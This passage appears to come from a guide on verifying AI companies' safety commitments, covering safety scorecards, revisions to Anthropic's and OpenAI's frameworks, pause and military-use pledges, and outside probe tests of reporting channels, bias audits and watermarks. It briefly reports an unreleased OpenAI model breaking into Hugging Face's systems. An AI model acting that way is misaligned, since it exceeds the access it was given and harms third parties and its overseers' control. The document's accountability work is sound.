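| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
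| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

An A is worth 4.0 on this scale, and a company gets the highest grade whose value its score reaches. OpenAI's 2.28 is therefore a C, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, although the report's text calls it a C+. As with the White House scores, small differences such as Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud mean little. Anthropic's first place is more secure, because it leads five of the six domains and most ways of weighting them would still put it first.

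Leaving the scoring weights open lets a reviewer decide that one grave failing outweighs several good policies, which a sum of yes-or-no marks does not allow. But it also means that outsiders cannot reproduce a grade. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers also cannot calculate how closely the reviewers agreed.

Scores also depend on which evidence is counted. Wang and colleagues credited Meta for its work with child-safety organisations, but one of the Index's reviewers called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues" and pointed to a $375 million jury finding. The Index gave Meta a D− for current harms. The two scorecards disagree partly because they cover different years and partly because Wang and colleagues excluded evidence from outside the company.

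#### Rhetoric and behaviour

One of the Index's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". According to the Future of Life Institute, leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or stance on legislation. The institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It also reports that four leading companies, including Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

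This is a reason to examine these companies more closely, but it does not show that any of them broke a specific promise. Much of the evidence concerns lobbying, and a chief executive can sincerely favour regulation while the company opposes a particular bill. One reviewer did directly accuse companies of "safety-washing", saying they market their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. That accusation fits the definition used here because it is about whether the evidence supports a company's claim.

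The institute admits it cannot independently verify companies' statements and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also says it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The institute warns readers not to rely on companies' stated commitments, so these are serious limits for its index. They matter less when a company discloses something unflattering. OpenAI, for example, indicated that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and it had no obvious motive to invent that.

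#### The institute's own position

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey.

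The direct effect on the grades is probably small. These are two of the ten indicators in one of six domains, so they would make up a thirtieth of the overall score if reviewers weighted the indicators equally. Going from the worst mark to the best on both would add about 0.13, which would turn xAI's F into a D− but would not lift OpenAI above Anthropic.

The choice of domains matters more. The existential safety domain covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. It counts for a sixth of the grade, and no company got better than a D+ in it. Mistral's leaders play down the risks from such systems, so the company would do badly in this domain even if it kept every promise. The Index therefore measures how well companies meet its reviewers' idea of adequate safety. That is legitimate, but a low grade is not in itself evidence of a broken promise or of safety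 washing.

### Two narrower scorecards

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. It assesses how well each framework identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how well it assigns responsibility for them. The ratings help identify frameworks with vague thresholds or no named decision-maker. But a company could get an excellent rating for a framework that its staff ignore, which is the first kind of decoupling.

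SaferAI's ratings are also not an independent check on the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for the Index's safety-frameworks domain, and SaferAI supplied the evidence for them, although the Index's reviewers decided the grades. If both rate a company's framework as weak, the two ratings may rest on the same evidence.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies only on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover subjects such as training data, computing power, testing and the effects of a model after release. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

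The average had been 58 in 2024, but the index has since changed many of its questions and some of its companies, so part of the fall may come from the new design. Some of it reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

A company that scores well on transparency does not always score well on keeping its promises. IBM, far ahead on transparency, scored only 53% on the White House commitments. Anthropic, which leads the AI Safety Index, is in a middle group that averages 36 for transparency. These results do not contradict one another, because the studies cover different periods and measure different things. But a company can usually find a scorecard on which it looks good, so a press release that cites one ranking is a reason to look up the others.

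### When there is no evidence

Anyone scoring a company has to decide how to score an indicator when they find no evidence. Suppose a company's promises are scored on 30 indicators. A checker finds that the company met 15 and failed 5, and finds no evidence either way on the other 10.

| What the checker does with the ten unknowns | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 15 ÷ 30 | 50% |
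| Leaves them out | 15 ÷ 20 | 75% |
| Counts them as met | 25 ÷ 30 | 83% |

The facts are the same in each row, but the company looks mediocre in the first and excellent in the last. Leaving out the unknowns when estimating a company's full record assumes that it behaves as well where outsiders can't see as where they can. This is a generous assumption, because companies tend to publish what flatters them.

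The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. A second company that had disclosed everything, met 18 indicators and failed 12 would score 60% under any of the three rules. It would beat the first company if unknowns counted as failures, and lose to it if the checker left them out. The checker can say only that the first company scores between 50% and 83% and the second scores 60%, so nobody yet knows which is better.

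The same calculation turns some of the White House scores into ranges. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon 20 points out of 30, or 67%. The scorers attributed eight of its ten zeros to a lack of evidence. For the other two, they found relevant material but judged it insufficient, because Amazon described its adversarial testing without giving the results, and its work on problems such as drug development was an ordinary commercial service. Amazon's score is therefore between 67% and 93%.

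#### The case for counting silence as failure

A company with a good record has every reason to publish it, so readers can suspect that one that publishes nothing has little to show. If missing information didn't lower a company's score, a company with bad results would be safest hiding them. Wang and colleagues add that the companies made these high-profile promises publicly and say they support transparency, so it is fair to expect some public account of how they kept them.

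Security is a weaker excuse for withholding information than it may seem. For each of the three indicators on protecting model weights, at least one company published enough to meet it, which suggests that the others could disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

Outsiders can check a promise to publish a document without inside access, because failing to publish it breaks the promise. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that neither had published one.

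#### The case against

Most of the White House commitments did not promise that companies would publish anything. Only the sixth, on public reporting, was a general promise to publish. A company that restricts access to its model weights has kept its promise even if it never says so, but readers may take a zero on a scorecard to mean that it broke the promise. Some companies may also not be allowed to describe what they have shared with governments or with one another.

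There is good evidence that companies often leave ordinary practices undisclosed. In 2024, the Transparency Index asked companies to submit reports instead of relying only on what they had already published. Wan and colleagues report that the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several explained that they used no human labour to create training data, so the question they had earlier left unanswered did not apply to them. For three developers, new disclosures made up about half of their points. The companies disclosed more because they were asked, and nothing suggests that they had transformed their conduct in the few months between the two editions.

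Counting silence as failure also favours companies whose staff have time to write. In the 2025 edition, companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to find for themselves. Companies in countries that rely on regulation may also look worse than they are when the expected evidence is a voluntary policy document. For this reason, the AI Safety Index gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law.

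The Index's reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. On whistleblowing at some of the lower-ranked companies, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation either. The absence of reports could mean that employees are content, that they are afraid to speak, or that nobody has looked. The Future of Life Institute decided that there was too little public information to grade companies on protecting model weights, whereas Wang and colleagues gave eleven companies zero.

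#### A workable rule

A single rule for missing evidence is a mistake, because the strongest arguments for counting silence as failure and for counting it as unknown apply to different kinds of promise. Silence should count as failure if the company promised to publish the evidence, or if the promised act could hardly happen without the public noticing. For example, people have to be able to find a bounty scheme to send it reports, and a campaign to educate citizens has to reach some of them. Access controls, talks with governments and private testing leave no public trace of this kind, so silence about them should count as unknown.

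Two of Amazon's eight blanks, on new bounties and on helping citizens understand AI, concern actions that would probably be visible to the public. Counting those two as failures and the other six as unknown narrows Amazon's possible score from 67–93% to 67–87%.

A checker who applies this rule needs four labels ("met", "failed", "unknown" and "not applicable") and should publish the number of each alongside any percentage. Recording who supplied the evidence for each "met" also helps.

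Before publishing, the checker should send each company a list of its items still marked "unknown", with a deadline and an offer to let a trusted third party look at anything too sensitive to release. The company's answer may settle an item. If the company refuses without giving a reason, the item stays "unknown", but the checker should record the refusal so that the next checker knows where to start.

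## Tracking changes to the promises themselves

A checker who scores a company only against its current promises will miss any promise that the company has loosened, because conduct that would have broken the old wording may comply with the new one. For example, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its dated online history of the policy that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and the version it published that day extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and had a fair reason for the change, since quarterly deadlines led to rushed tests. But someone who reads only the current rules and skips the change log at the back of the policy won't learn that the interval used to be three months.

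### How to compare two versions

The first step is to save every version of a policy, because a company's own archive may have gaps. Anthropic's page links to all eight versions of the RSP up to May 2026, but it offers redlines (copies with the changes marked) for only four. Version 3.0, by far the largest change, has no redline there. Its change-log entry calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement for details.

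Software can then compare the texts line by line, although it also flags trivial edits. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial tracker, logged a new version of an OpenAI safety document in August 2026 because the company had swapped a link to a news article on the same page. If a company rewrites the whole document, the software marks almost every line, so the checker has to list the promises in the old text and find out what became of each, using the seven points described earlier (whom the promise binds, which models it covers, and so on).

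Each change gets one of four labels: stronger, weaker, clearer or moved elsewhere. The company's own description of a change is an unreliable guide to which label fits. Anthropic called version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, "a minor revision" to a footnote. Under the revision, ASL-3, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards Anthropic had defined in detail, no longer required security that could stop sophisticated insiders. These are employees who have lasting access to model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users getting round its safeguards. That may be right, but the change still weakened the promise, and it took effect in the same month that Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model.

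A clarification can also change a threshold. Version 3.0 set one at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Version 3.1 specified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, rather than doubling researchers' productivity. The new wording is clearer, but it probably makes the threshold harder to reach than under the other reading, because progress depends on chips as well as researchers.

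If a promise has moved elsewhere, the checker should ask whether it is still as binding. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for its most capable models. The company said it would deal with the subject through other policies, including a ban on using its tools for political campaigning. Unlike the framework, that ban restricts users rather than OpenAI's own releases.

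The last step is to put each change on a timeline with model releases and test results. Zvi noted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, right before releasing its o3 model. Timing like this is a reason to examine a change more closely, but companies now release models so often that almost any date is close to a release.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

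The most disputed revision so far took effect on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with version 3.0 (2026). The table compares the main points of the two versions.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
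| Safeguards for more dangerous future models | Anthropic's own requirements | Recommendations to the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Careless rivals | A footnote: "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | The main reason for the new structure |
| AI that can do an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job | Anthropic must write a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
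| Regular reports | Summaries of test results when it deploys a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Notice of changes | Publication "before any changes take effect" | Publication "prior to or on its effective date" |

The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. This contradicts the introduction to version 3.0, which describes the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research organisation GovAI, trace the clause to 2023, when it covered only an "extreme emergency" such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in October 2024, so the pause had depended on rivals'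 behaviour for sixteen months before the condition appeared in the main text.

In version 3.0, Anthropic still promises a delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and no competitor is close. It also promises one if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic needs time to match them. Neither promise applies when a close competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite.

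Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. It promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is comparable. It also promised to publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, which it says are "not hard commitments".

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a similar condition. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

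OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's footnote, which set no minimum level of protection and applied even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold. If two companies both adopted OpenAI's clause, neither could use it to undercut the other. But if a rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still be more protective. The main limit would then be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

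The same revision changed the rule for releasing models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". It can now release a model with "High" capabilities if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the two rules are closer than they seem. The new rule, however, lacks a measurable standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison of the two texts, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the passages on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance.

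In its framework, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of models with "Critical" capabilities, the highest level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The pause came after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

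On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The post still linked to the April 2025 framework, and OpenAI released Astra two days later without first updating the framework. That broke no promise, because OpenAI had said only that it expected to make an update. Whether OpenAI obeyed the framework's rule to halt development is less clear, because smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. The answer depends on when OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards, which internal records should show. The first thing to check in any rewritten framework is whether it still contains the words "halt further development".

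A company can also change a promise without editing it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the rule applied only to models that can also act independently for long periods. The framework's table mentions such autonomy only in the column describing the risk, not in the column of required safeguards, so OpenAI's reading is hard to support. A checker should log interpretations like this one alongside changes to the text.

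### Google DeepMind and Meta

The AI Safety Index's reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on pausing, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The four did not all make the same promise, so a checker should compare each company's texts before repeating the charge.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model neared a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This made Google's promises conditional on its competitors a year before Anthropic's rewrite, and with far less public argument.

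In its first framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk. But the risk counted as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which it would not do if a rival's model already offered the same help. This condition was there from the start, so the checker has to read the definitions as well as compare versions.

### The competition argument

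In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

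Its central argument is that a careful company could make the world less safe by pausing while its competitors continue. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so a lone pause would leave the danger from the others in place. The company would also fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, while "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

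This conclusion holds only if the company is more careful than those that would overtake it, and if its pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down. Williams and Freund doubt the second assumption. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the risks were serious, and might have prompted collective action. A company would be unlikely to pause unless it meant what it said, but it gives up much less by admitting to high risk in a report while going ahead with the release.

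Every company can also make this argument at the same time. Suppose three developers each consider the other two careless, and each lowers its safeguards, arguing that it adds little to the total risk. All three would then be less safe while still following their policies.

Critics reply that a promise was never binding if a company can drop it because of competition. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a pause rule matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

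That last conclusion goes too far. Anthropic says the RSP pushed it to develop the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block help with biological weapons, and it kept those safeguards. The critics have the better case on the pause itself, because Anthropic dropped the rule before anyone could see whether it would obey it when that required a serious sacrifice.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it on different grounds. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. The pressure is a real problem, because the company with the most to lose from a bad test result should not be the one interpreting it. But it is as good a reason to have an outsider interpret the results as it is to drop the rule.

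### Military use

Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies also withdrew or narrowed their bans on military use.

| Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policy banned "military and warfare" | From January 2024, banned using its services to develop or use weapons, but no longer military use in general |
| Meta | Banned military use of its Llama models | From November 2024, made an exception for US national-security agencies and their contractors |
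| Google | AI Principles ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms | Removed both exclusions in February 2025 |

OpenAI presented its change as making the policy clearer, and it was journalists who pointed out that the general ban was gone. The new wording may well be clearer, but it also permits more, so the right label is "weaker". Google announced its change openly and argued that democracies should lead in AI development at a time of global competition, which is the competition argument applied to countries instead of companies.

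People who want democratic armies to have good AI may welcome these changes. A checker only has to record that the companies withdrew a promise, when they withdrew it and what remains of it. Some limits have survived, and in 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms rather than give up its own limits.

### Revision or retreat?

Companies wrote the first safety frameworks when their models were little more than chatbots, so some revision was inevitable. To tell a reasonable revision from a retreat, a checker can ask whether the company announced the change, made it before the relevant threshold was near, gave reasons, and replaced any protection it removed with an equal one. The answers can be mixed, as they are for RSP 3.0.

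**Was it announced?** Yes, but the most important part was easy to miss. Anthropic's announcement does not contain the word "pause", but in a separate blog post quoted by Williams and Freund, Karnofsky called the move away from implied commitments to pause "the biggest change". Anthropic also published the new text on the day it took effect. This arguably broke the old policy, which required earlier publication, though the new policy allows publication on the same day.

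The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that Anthropic dropped its pause rule to escape an imminent pause. Anthropic says it acted "before we reach these higher levels". Two weeks earlier, it had written that ruling out one threshold, for AI that could replace an entry-level researcher, was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had introduced in 2025, and a written case about the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals, but would not have forced a pause on its own. A pause was more likely at the levels above, for which Anthropic had not yet fully defined the safeguards.

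**Did it give reasons?** It gave detailed ones, including the unflattering admission that parts of its original plan had failed.

**No equal protection replaced the earlier commitment.** The new risk reports disclose more than Anthropic did before, especially about models it uses only internally, but disclosing a danger does not reduce it. Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information, and Anthropic itself decides whether each condition is met. Williams and Freund still came to view the update more favourably than they had at first, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment the company would not follow.

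Version 3.0 is therefore a retreat, though Anthropic made it publicly and explained it at length. The charge of safety washing fits the earlier versions better. Version 2.2 opens by calling the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but the exception for when rivals are careless is in a footnote on page 13. Williams and Freund say that many people took the pause commitment to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The company presented its promise as firmer than it was, although no public evidence shows that it released a model the old rule would have stopped.

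## Testing conduct from outside the company

Old and new wordings show only what a company has promised. Some promises have effects that anyone can observe, so a checker can test them without relying on the company's account. If a company says its image generator marks every picture as AI-made, a checker can generate some pictures and look for the mark. This is one of the unannounced tests at the top of the ladder of evidence, also called probe tests.

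A good probe test has seven steps:

1. Choose a promise with an outwardly visible effect, such as a label, a reply or a published document.
2. Write the pass rule before the first test, including what will count as unclear. "The downloaded file contains a mark that a free public tool can read" is a usable rule.
3. List the cases the promise covers and draw a random sample from them.
4. Act as an ordinary user, with a normal account and default settings, because a company that recognises a tester may serve a different system.
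5. Record everything: the date, the product version, the exact input, the output file and a screenshot. Keep the passes as well as the failures.
6. Send the company the results before publication and invite a reply by a set date.
7. Repeat the test some months later under the same rule.

### How many probes are enough

Suppose a product breaks a promise in a proportion *p* of cases. A single random probe finds no breach with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent probes all find none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, 59 probes have a 95% chance of finding one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048.

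| How often the breach occurs | Probes needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives the highest breach rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding no breach in *n* probes. That rate is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/*n* for all but very small samples. After 59 clean probes the true rate could still be about 5%, and after 300 it could be 1%, so a checker cannot conclude from any number of clean probes that breaches never happen.

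The arithmetic assumes that the probes are random and independent. Sixty near-identical prompts, sent from one account in one afternoon, may reveal little more than a single probe. The arithmetic also assumes that the checker recognises every breach. If the checker's tool spots only 80% of the unmarked pictures, a 5% fault rate looks like 4%, and the number of probes needed rises from 59 to 74.

One recorded failure is enough to refute a promise that covers every case. Most promises are looser, and for those, how often the model fails matters more than any single example. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that anyone reporting a flaw in a model's output state how often it appears for relevant prompts. This also protects the company, because a screenshot of one bad answer doesn't show whether the model gives such answers one time in three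 or one time in a million.

### Writing to the vulnerability channels

In February 2024 an outside researcher, acting in a personal capacity, looked up how AI companies received reports of faults and sent them test reports to see whether the channels worked. The test covered ordinary security holes and "model vulnerabilities", faults in a model's behaviour such as weakness to jailbreaks. The researcher scored each company out of 20.

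| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 20 | Google, Nvidia |
| 18 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
| 12 to 16 | Inflection (16), Meta (14), Anthropic (13), Cohere (12), OpenAI (12) |
| 4 to 9 | Salesforce (9), Adobe (6), Amazon (6), IBM (5), Palantir (5), Scale AI (4) |
| 1 | Stability AI |

Twelve of the 16 companies scored below 17 points, which a company could have earned just by listing an email address and answering the messages sent to it. The researcher found every company's press address within minutes, so the companies clearly knew how to run a contact point. Reports about security holes fared better than reports about models, and companies that handled both through one process did better than those that separated them.

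The results for Adobe and Amazon show why it is worth writing to a reporting channel as well as reading about it. Each company scored only 6 here, though both later got credit on the White House scorecard for including AI systems in their bounty schemes. The two exercises assessed different things at different times, so their results don't contradict each other, but a researcher with a fault to report would have learned more from the one that tested the channels by writing to them.

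The low scores are weaker evidence of broken promises than they look. The British government had asked companies for "clear, user-friendly" reporting processes, and seven of the 16 had made commitments in response. The four lowest scorers (Stability AI, Scale AI, IBM and Palantir) had not. They had signed only the White House text, and a company could keep the bounty promise in that text even if its contact page was hard to find.

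A single unanswered message also proves little. If a company answers four out of five reports sent to a channel, it will ignore a given report 20% of the time, but it will ignore three independent reports in a row less than 1% of the time. Sending three reports over several weeks is therefore a much fairer test.

These scores are out of date and should not be quoted as a description of the channels today. The closest recent work is the poster *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, 2026), which sorts 264 AI vendors by whether their policies welcome reports of AI faults, exclude them or leave the matter unclear. Its sample is far larger, but it studies only policies, so a vendor with an excellent policy would look fine even if nobody read the reports it received.

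A company may also reply to a report without fixing the fault. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on the experience of FAR.AI, a nonprofit he leads that tests models for many of the leading developers. He says the companies listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. A tester who wants to know whether a reporting channel improves safety should therefore test for the fault again a few months later.

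### Looking for New York's bias audits

The largest probe test of an AI transparency rule examined employers' compliance with a law rather than AI developers' voluntary promises. New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool.

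For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students to look for these documents as a job seeker would. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of 511, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes. The researchers told them to save anything that might be relevant, then discarded the false positives.

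They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

Wright and colleagues explain why it would be wrong to conclude that 95% of employers are breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be withholding an unflattering audit. The researchers call this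 "null compliance", and because an outsider can't tell a breach from an exemption, it belongs under "unknown" in a scorecard.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' invitation to reply, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that met the researchers' definition. These replies are disclosure evidence from a small, self-selected group, but they show that the searches missed some documents and that at least some employers for which no audit was found may not have broken the law.

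The audits that did appear were suspiciously good. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fail this test, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 80% before the students began. Wright and colleagues could not establish why, and the employer did not answer them. The pattern is what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, but the data can't prove that they were.

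Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024, and reported extensive difficulties in identifying and archiving them. The city keeps no central register, so nobody knows what share of all audits they found.

#### Testing the regulator

The New York State Comptroller later applied the same approach to the agency that enforces the law, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results, which the Comptroller published in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed 32 companies' published audits, in which the agency had found only one problem.

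The staff also telephoned the city's 311 helpline with questions about automated hiring tools, and 75% of these test calls never reached the agency. This was a serious problem because the system relied on complaints. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints under the law when they published their study, but with so many calls failing to reach the agency, the absence of complaints was almost worthless as evidence that employers were complying.

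The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. It has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Repeating the test calls would cheaply show whether the helpline has improved too.

### Watermarks and labels

Watermarking had the highest average score of any White House commitment when scorers relied on company documents. Tests of the products give worse results, although they cover many more companies than the signatories.

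Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators. They asked each for a harmless picture ("A PhD student") and an obvious deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the deepfake, they asked for one of a flood in Maastricht instead. They saved the images as a user would and used detectors to check them for metadata (text stored inside the image file), two kinds of invisible watermark that have public detectors, and Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin based on an industry standard called C2PA.

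Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) put some machine-readable mark in their images, but five of these marked only some of them. Eight of the ten systems from companies that ran their own models had a mark, compared with 11 of the other 40. The developers' marks often disappeared when somebody else built an app on the same model. A promise by a model's developer may therefore cover only a small part of the images the model produces.

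Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems put one on the deepfake, but users could avoid it in five of those, for instance by paying for a subscription. Only four systems (8%) always applied one.

The study is good evidence about the market, but two features of its design make it weak evidence about any single company or product. First, a system could pass if the provider's documentation mentioned a mark, even if the detectors found nothing. This was reasonable because some companies, including Meta, use watermarks that outsiders have no tool to read, but it meant that a system could pass a test of conduct because of what its provider disclosed rather than what the system did. Second, the researchers generated as few as two images per system. A generator that marks only 70% of its images would pass a two-image test 49% of the time, and a fault that occurs in 5% of images would show up in less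 than 10% of such tests.

#### What happens after upload

A mark is of little use to ordinary viewers unless the platform showing the image reads it and displays a label. In an October 2025 audit, the news outlet Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest did best, correctly labelling 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as work in progress. Google and LinkedIn did not respond.

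Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports the March 2026 retest, which used more than 200 new items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the items they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved. Chance could put that figure anywhere from about 9% to 22%, so bad luck does not explain Instagram's last place. But the test images were not a random sample of what users upload, and a different mix of generators and devices would have changed every platform's percentage.

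Such a test also has to establish which company failed. A label appears only if the generator writes a signal into the file, the signal survives the upload, and the platform looks for it and displays the result. In the March audit, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. *AI disclosure on social media*, published by IPTC, which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, says this was because they were not reading the metadata field that Meta uses. Indicator criticised Meta for apparently leaving out Content Credentials, which Meta helps to promote as a member of the C2PA steering committee. Both explanations can be true. A tester can separate them by inspecting each file before uploading it and again after downloading it.

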